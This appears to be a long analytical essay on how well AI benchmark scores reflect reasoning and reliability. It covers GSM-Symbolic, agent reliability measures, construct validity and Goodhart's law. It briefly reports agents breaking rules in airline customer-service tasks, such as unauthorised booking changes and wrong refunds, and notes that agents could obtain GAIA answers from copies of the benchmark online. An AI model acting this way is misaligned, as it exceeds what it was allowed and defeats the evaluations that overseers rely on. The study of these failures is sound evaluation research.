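According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores. They therefore often already have the data to report what share of questions a model solves every time.

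A model can be reliably right about one version of a problem and reliably wrong about another. Evaluators have to test different versions to detect this, because repeating the same one can't reveal it.

### New numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and with conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as a whole number of toys. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals, and tested 25 models. In a harder version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

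| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps they had seen in training.

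The drop in scores on problems with new numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. To test its significance, the researchers treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, but a score on 100 problems has a wide margin of error. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, which is within the 95% interval around 88% (about 80% to 93%). *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) allowed for this error and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed weak signs of a decline.

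Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers tended to be bigger. In the original paper's example template, the total number of toys ranged from 100 to 500, whereas the GSM8K problem had 62. Small models make more mistakes when they add longer numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the critics estimated that larger numbers alone would lower the score on that template by 4.5 points, compared with a total drop of 5.9 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their result is not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they didn't think extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper's main point.

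The critics' test has a weakness of its own. It treats the old and new problems as unrelated, although each new problem shares a template with an old one, and a test that uses this pairing can detect smaller drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a model of this form to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + uₜ

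Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a new problem and 0 for an original, and uₜ is an adjustment for how easy template t is. Eight of the 20 models had a b reliably below zero, where chance alone would produce about one significant result. After a term was added for the size of the numbers in each problem, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt and found that the eight models had different faults. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new problems when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Gemma 2B recovered when the format had it list the known quantities first, so it had probably been losing track of what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when the format was unfamiliar. They found no explanation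 other than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues had favored, patterns learned in training, for only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral.

This greatly weakens the claim that changing the numbers in a problem exposes a general inability to reason. It does not show that the other 12 models were stable, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop of a few points. The re-analysis also covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all of which are now old.

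### When an irrelevant clause might matter

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more, and Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was statistically significant for all 25 models. In the standard example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Most of the drop remained even when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

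One objection is that the clauses weren't always irrelevant. Someone who mentions five small kiwis in a mathematics problem may well want the reader to do something with them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 problems. With all of these included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. For example, it kept a clause about a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the problem, but removed one about the same bags holding 8 kg each last season. On those 117 problems, accuracy was only 0 to 2 points lower with the added clause than without it, too little to distinguish from no drop.

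This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original collapse, and that leading models can ignore a clause when it plainly doesn't apply. But the filter may partly explain this result, because other strong models probably also ignore the clauses that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant. The sample of 117 problems is also too small to rule out a drop of several points. A second model judged the clauses more leniently, keeping 36% instead of 12%, and the drop was still not significant.

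Ambiguity doesn't excuse every error in the original experiment either. One problem is to find what some school supplies cost now, given their current prices and the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took 10% off the current prices. When a clause is ambiguous, a good reply would state the assumption or include a clarifying question, but a grader that reads only the last number can't give credit for that.

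Newer models also do better when the familiar words are removed altogether. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. The researchers then removed every meaningful name from the descriptions, which left the logic intact but gave the models no familiar words to rely on. Gemini solved fewer problems than before but remained competitive with the strongest planning programs. GPT-3.5, from a few years earlier, had solved none even with the names in place.

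### The Alice in Wonderland problems

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2024 and early 2025 this problem: Alice has some brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers, none larger than 7, and asked each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts.

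The best model, GPT-4o, was right 59% of the time, and most of the others were below 40%. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Running only one of these versions repeatedly would have made GPT-4 look stable. A majority vote would not have helped either, because the most common answer was wrong on the versions that models usually failed.

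Large numbers can't explain this, and the researchers ruled out several other causes by keeping the description of the family and changing the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, whatever the numbers. So they could read the text, do the sum and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't reliably combine these steps to work out how many sisters her brother has.

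By then the original problem was public, and models might have trained on it. The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on other versions, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70% | 95% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
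| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69% | 90% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

Scores on competition mathematics barely predict how these models do on the much easier problem about friends. The critics' third premise depends on cases like this, in which a model with a high score fails unpredictably on something simple. But the results are little evidence of how common such cases are, because all the versions are close variants of one puzzle, a limitation that Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 0.3% from a model that gets 94% on MATH-500 may well come from one consistent misreading of the text. Two stronger models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% across three versions of the puzzle, and their scores varied much less when the numbers changed, though the researchers couldn't rule out that those models had seen similar problems in training.

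### The evaluator's own choices

Evaluators change test conditions without meaning to, because a benchmark's name doesn't specify the prompt, the temperature or the software around the model. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. The default temperature was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other.

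Differences in prompt and temperature probably matter little for this benchmark. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when nothing in the setup changed. Older models were much more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

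With agents, the setup matters far more, especially the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Gaps between competing models are often smaller than that, so differences in a table of developers' own figures may reflect the harnesses as much as the models. Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a model can do in the product its developer built for it.

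The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts, and some hosts cut replies short or returned empty ones. Amazon Bedrock, reached through an intermediary service, never received the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. A buyer who picks a model by its published score and then rents it from the cheapest host may get noticeably worse performance.

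Because prompts also change in production, some researchers treat sensitivity to them as a property worth measuring. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on fixed sets of questions from GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. One prompt asked for only the option letter, another for brevity, and another for careful checking. They reported the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores across prompts.

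The standard deviation ranged from 0.63 points for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 2.63 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 66.8%, almost the same as Flash-Lite's 67.3%, but its standard deviation was 1.51. Which of the two scores higher may depend on the prompt.

These figures combine three benchmarks, which hides large differences between them. Flash-Lite's standard deviation was 2.63 points overall but 11.07 on MMLU-Pro alone. A company whose work resembles MMLU-Pro would learn little about the risk of such variation from the overall figure. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' calculation, this one also doesn't subtract ordinary variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

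Song and colleagues convert the standard deviations into grades modelled on credit ratings, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of models to BBB for the least steady. The grades are relative, so about a quarter of the models will get BBB however steady they all become. The grades also don't measure ability. Qwen3-32B got AAA with an average score of 59%, which was below the median. The researchers advise companies that use agents or face costly errors to shortlist the steadiest models, then choose the most accurate of those. For a single, tightly controlled prompt, they say accuracy can matter more.

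## What benchmark scores predict, and whether reliability rises with them

Experiments have found accurate models that were poorly calibrated, failed to abstain when they should have, or gave unstable answers. Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee reliability, but it could still be a good guide if most accurate models are also reliable. To find out, researchers have to measure both in the same models on the same tasks.

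In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 15 models working as agents. They took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and turned it into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
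| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
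| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

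Consistency and robustness together cover stability. None of the measures tests abstention.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that may involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

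Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked it how confident it was. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by changing a booking without authorisation.

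If a share p of the runs on a task succeed, the agent's outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, all successes or all failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier measure for predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

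### Which measures improved

The models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although they are more accurate. The tracker has no results for models released since.

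The overall gain was small, with clear improvement in some areas and little in others. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some still did much worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

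Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An insurer using such a model might find that the model's average confidence had become more accurate but its doubtful answers were no easier to pick out.

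### Whether the average supports the conclusion

The tracker's scores for individual agents are more mixed than its headline that reliability lags behind accuracy. Six of the 15 agents are shown below, in order of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability (Brier) | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
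| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so a buyer could rank the agents by reliability fairly well from their accuracy scores alone. Reliability rises slowly, by about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy, but the two scales aren't comparable. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability average, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to improve.

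Predictability has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. This strong correlation is also partly a result of how predictability is calculated. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gets a Brier measure equal to its accuracy, because each success contributes 1 and each failure 0. Its calibration measure also equals its accuracy. If such an agent went from 17% to 80% accuracy, both measures would rise from 0.17 to 0.80 even though it had become no better at predicting its failures.

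The most accurate agent may be close to claiming 100% confidence every time. It scores 0.80 on calibration and 0.81 on the Brier measure, almost exactly what it would get by doing so, and its AUROC is barely better than chance. The agent with 74.6% accuracy scores 0.93 on calibration and has an AUROC of 0.75. It fails slightly more often, but its confidence is much more useful for deciding which work to check.

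An agent's average outcome consistency over a benchmark can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its accuracy. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so very accurate agents have to be fairly consistent. Very inaccurate ones do too, because failing every time counts as consistent. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. This could partly explain why small models look as consistent as large ones.

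The consistency figures in the first version of the study were wrong. Its formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula somewhat overstates consistency when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because five runs often split 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. Princeton University also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies of the benchmark online.

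The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks. With that few, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% is about 15 points either way, and repeating the same tasks doesn't narrow it much. Reliability also improved by different amounts on the two benchmarks, so their average describes neither well. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that a different harness might give different results. Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy doesn't fall if a paraphrase makes a model fail some tasks and succeed at as many others, and the same is true of Rabanser and colleagues' robustness ratios.

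The equal weights matter less than the measures being averaged. Rabanser and colleagues encourage users to choose their own weights, so a company could give consistency twice the weight of the other two dimensions. But no choice of weights would separate how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures from how often it fails, because the Brier measure combines the two. AUROC, which the overall score leaves out, comes closer to isolating how well confidence predicts failure.

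Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept it at 100% accuracy, where an agent always succeeds and can truthfully claim complete confidence, but reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that developers keep making harder tests. The agents with 80.0% and 74.6% accuracy support their reply. The study is therefore better evidence that accurate agents can differ in reliability than that reliability has stalled. Premise 3 has the strongest support for discrimination and consistency, and weaker support for robustness to faults and changed formats, where nearly every agent did well.

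### Rankings that survive a new test

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores reveal little about reliability. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat other programs on the image benchmark ImageNet and helped start the deep learning boom. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts this in a profile of Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drive progress despite their faults.

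One possible reason is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate measures of their absolute performance, as happened when Recht and colleagues retested ImageNet models on new pictures in 2019. The ranking held even though researchers had spent years comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures and keeping whatever scored best. In theory, this should have made the ranking unreliable, because a model could have reached the top by suiting those particular pictures and then lost its place on new ones.

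In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, treats the retest as proof that rankings can hold up on a new test, but not that they always do. The new pictures were somewhat harder, but the kind of task was the same. The retest doesn't show whether rankings hold up when a benchmark's answers have leaked into some models' training data. Rankings can also mislead when some families of models have been trained more than others on the type of task being tested, a problem that Hardt and two co-authors examined in 2025.

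Ranking models also requires scores that differ, but close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, according to research that Koyejo cites. Even a sound ranking by accuracy can differ from a ranking by reliability. In Princeton's table, the agent with the highest overall reliability ranks fourth in accuracy.

### What different tests have in common

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, which suggests that benchmarks measure more than their own quirks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyses a large sample of models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of results, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to recommending films. The average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking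 up attributes in a list, and 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

Model size explains some of this, since larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation fell to 0.48. The remaining correlation could reflect one or more shared abilities, but it could also arise because some developers used better data or trained their models harder on tests of this kind. The correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

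All 19 subtasks count right answers, so the analysis can't reveal whether other qualities rise with accuracy. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) comes closer because it includes tests of safety. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, took the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and fitted a model from educational testing called multidimensional item response theory. In a standard version with two abilities, the chance of a right answer is:

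P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The method estimates them all from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure.

Ai2 found two main abilities, which it identified as general reasoning and safety. MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.97 with the reasoning estimate. Scores on WildJailbreak, which mostly tests whether models comply with disguised harmful requests, correlated at only 0.14 with reasoning but at 0.90 in absolute value with safety. Some benchmark labels were misleading. Developers usually count BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety benchmark, but its scores mostly tracked reasoning (0.85).

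Right answers on different reasoning tests seem to have a common source, which supports the defenders of benchmarks. But the same analysis found that safety varies largely independently of reasoning, which a table of reasoning scores would not have revealed. Calibration might be similarly independent, or it might track reasoning. BenchMIRT can't show which, because the abilities it identifies depend on the tests included, and none of its 16 benchmarks required models to state their confidence.

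### Predicting results on unseen questions

A stronger defence of benchmarks would be that their results predict performance on work a model hasn't tried. Kearns tested this with what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. It treats a model's score on each subtask, after rescaling, as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Each ability in turn depends partly on the model's size:

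score on subtask i = Σₖ Lᵢₖ Fₖ + error

Fₖ = wₖ × log(n) + remainder

Lᵢₖ is how much subtask i draws on ability k, Fₖ is the model's level of that ability, and n is its number of parameters. The error term matters because a benchmark score is a noisy measurement. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability.

Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models to learn how scores on the hidden subtask depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The ability estimates predicted scores better than size did on all 19 subtasks, so results on some tests do help predict results on others.

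The advantage over the best rival method, observational scaling laws, is much less certain. That method compresses the scores into a few components without separating out measurement error. Its average error was 1.473, and the difference from the new model's error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from a single subtask. Kearns also reports that the new model replaces one dominant factor, which mostly reflected size, with several more balanced ones. But a version without the size term found nearly the same factors once the scores had been rescaled, so the rescaling seems to explain most of the change.

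A user can't tell from a predicted average score which answers to trust. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict success on individual questions. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of these, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

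A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had an ability of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem has a demand of 2 on that scale, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems whose demands are often 4 or 5. People have called both benchmarks tests of mathematical reasoning, so researchers could use the same model to argue either that language models can reason or that they can't.

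Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to check construct validity, by asking whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it claimed to measure and made only low demands on others. None met both conditions. For instance, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable knowledge of the social and applied sciences.

The researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. Each program used the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The AUROC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The average calibration error was 0.04 or below in all three cases.

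Zhou and colleagues compare this with the AUROC of 0.5 that comes from using a model's average accuracy, which assigns the same chance to every question. This comparison makes their method look somewhat better than it should, because GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% to 99% across the 20 benchmarks, so anyone who knew which benchmark a question came from could already do better than 0.5. Ai2 used a tougher comparison for BenchMIRT, which correctly predicted 79% of results on held-out questions, against 70% for a method that assumes a model will do about as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole.

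Microsoft's *ADeLe* post about the *Nature* paper gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), which is not the percentage of predictions that are right.

Such predictions could partly make up for a model's own poor calibration. An insurer might send a question to staff because an outside program predicts that the model will fail, regardless of the confidence the model reports. But the program first needs thousands of graded answers from that model, and it predicts some models less well than others. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that on new benchmarks the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, and by less for the others. They attribute this partly to having too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. All 15 models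 in the preprint are now old, as are the 100 in BenchMIRT, which date from March 2025 or earlier.

BenchMIRT uses more information about individual questions than a benchmark's plain average does, but Ai2 found that the average was slightly better at predicting how models would rank on randomly chosen held-out questions. The average is therefore a good choice for someone who only wants to know which of two models will get more answers right on the same kind of test.

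### Compass and certificate

Whether that is enough depends on the decision. Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass when people use it to tell which of two models is better, and a certificate when they use it to decide that a model is fit for a job. A compass only has to rank the models correctly, but a certificate has to indicate how well a model will perform where people will use it, so the same score can be good for one purpose and useless for the other.

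Educational evaluators have similarly distinguished, since the 1960s, between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are still working on it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. Koyejo links this distinction to where people work, citing interviews by Hardy and colleagues with people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research. People in product and policy jobs often found benchmarks, including some built by their own organisations, inadequate for substantial decisions.

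Much of the dispute over benchmarks arises because defenders and critics are answering different questions. Defenders point to stable rankings, correlated scores and years of progress, which support using benchmarks to compare models and track improvement. Critics conclude that a high score is weak evidence of sound reasoning in production. Both can be right, so an insurer could reasonably use published scores to cut twenty models to three, then test those three on its own questions before letting any of them answer customers.

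Accuracy scores seem to predict fairly well which model will be more accurate on similar work. They are worse at predicting which will be more consistent. Princeton's data show a correlation of 0.54 between accuracy and consistency, but with only 15 agents, the true relationship could be anything from almost none to a strong one. A buyer who cares most about consistency therefore needs a benchmark that measures it, even just to draw up a shortlist.

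Who is harmed by a mistake also depends on how the score is used. A developer who misreads a score while using it to guide training wastes some training time, and the loss usually falls on the developer. When a company wrongly treats a score as proof that a model is reliable, the harm usually falls on customers who had no part in the decision. A company can reduce that risk by running a pilot before it commits. Koyejo notes that regulators are less able to do this, since many of their tools work only after a product is in use. They also have to expect developers to optimise for whatever score the rules require.

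## How optimising for a score separates it from ability

Developers already optimise for public benchmarks, as the critics' fourth premise claims, and some describe how in their technical reports. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidate mixes on benchmarks. Stability AI rewrote some of the training text for StableLM 2 to look more like questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt collected these examples in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). Developers also have a commercial motive, because a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its adoption (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026).

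The fifth premise, that optimising for a score neglects and sometimes harms whatever the score leaves out, is harder to establish.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. Policymakers had tried to steer the economy using statistical relationships that had been stable in the past. Goodhart observed that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997: "When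 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart describes a correlation that breaks down. Campbell also describes damage to the activity itself, which the fifth premise depends on. Strathern's wording is too strong for benchmarks, because a measure can become less informative and still be useful.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to group under that name. The table gives a benchmark example of each.

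| Variant | What separates the score from the goal | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors | A company tests 20 versions of a model on 100 questions and releases the top scorer |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal holds in the usual range but not at extreme values | Near 100%, most of the remaining questions have mistakes in the answer key, so a model gains only by matching those mistakes |
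| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A developer drills a model on choosing between options A to D, which raises its score but teaches it no new facts |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the score | A leaderboard's operator wants to find the best model, but a developer who wants first place enters a version tuned to please the voters |

### How much of a high score is luck

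Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant unavoidable, because no measure is exact. In their simple model, a score is ability plus normally distributed noise. Suppose that ability varies between models with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and that the noise is independent of ability and has a variance of 25. The expected ability of a model with a given score is then:

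Expected ability = average + 100 / (100 + 25) × (score − average)

A model that scores 20 points above average has an expected ability 16 points above average, and the other 4 points are luck. If the noise has a variance of 100, a model with the same score has an expected ability only 10 points above average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as probably the easiest variant to correct, since anyone who knows the variances can shrink the scores accordingly. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change the ranking. The model with the highest score still has the highest expected ability, so a buyer who relies on the raw scores picks the right model but overestimates its ability.

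The ranking is less safe to rely on if very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong one, under which it harms that goal.

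Contamination can cause large errors of this kind. Suppose ability varies as before and the test has no other noise, but one model in 100 was trained on the answers, which adds 40 points to its score. A model that scores 20 points above average was almost certainly not trained on them, and its expected ability is 19.6 points above average. If a model scores 40 points above average, there is a 97% chance that it was. Its expected ability is only about 1 point above average, so a buyer would do better to choose the model with the lower score.

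Luck can also affect which questions end up in a benchmark. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 describes a benchmark maker who tries out questions on a leading model and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. That model scores 0% when the benchmark comes out. If errors were independent, a new model of the same ability would score about 70%, which would look like a breakthrough. Models tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it may explain part of the rise in scores on HLE, whose makers chose questions in a similar way.

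All these calculations concern selection among finished models or questions, but training changes the model itself. If training against a test raises a model's score by 20 points, the gain could be ability, skill at that particular test, or both. The variances among earlier models don't show which.

### Why unmeasured qualities can suffer

Economists have a standard account of how rewarding one kind of work can reduce another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

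A simplified version, without the risk and uncertainty in the original model, shows how this could apply to an AI developer. The developer puts effort a into accuracy and effort r into reliability, at a total cost of:

Cost = (a² + r²) / 2 + k × a × r

If k is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, perhaps because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. The developer earns pₐ for each unit of accuracy work, through benchmark scores, and pᵣ for each unit of reliability work, through customers who notice the difference. As long as neither result is negative, its profit is highest when:

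a = (pₐ − k × pᵣ) / (1 − k²)

r = (pᵣ − k × pₐ) / (1 − k²)

The table shows what happens when the reward for accuracy doubles from 1 to 2 and the reward for reliability stays at 1.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Accuracy work, before and after | Reliability work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 → 2.00 | 0.67 → 0 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1.00 → 2.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
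| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 2.00 → 3.33 | 2.00 → 2.67 |

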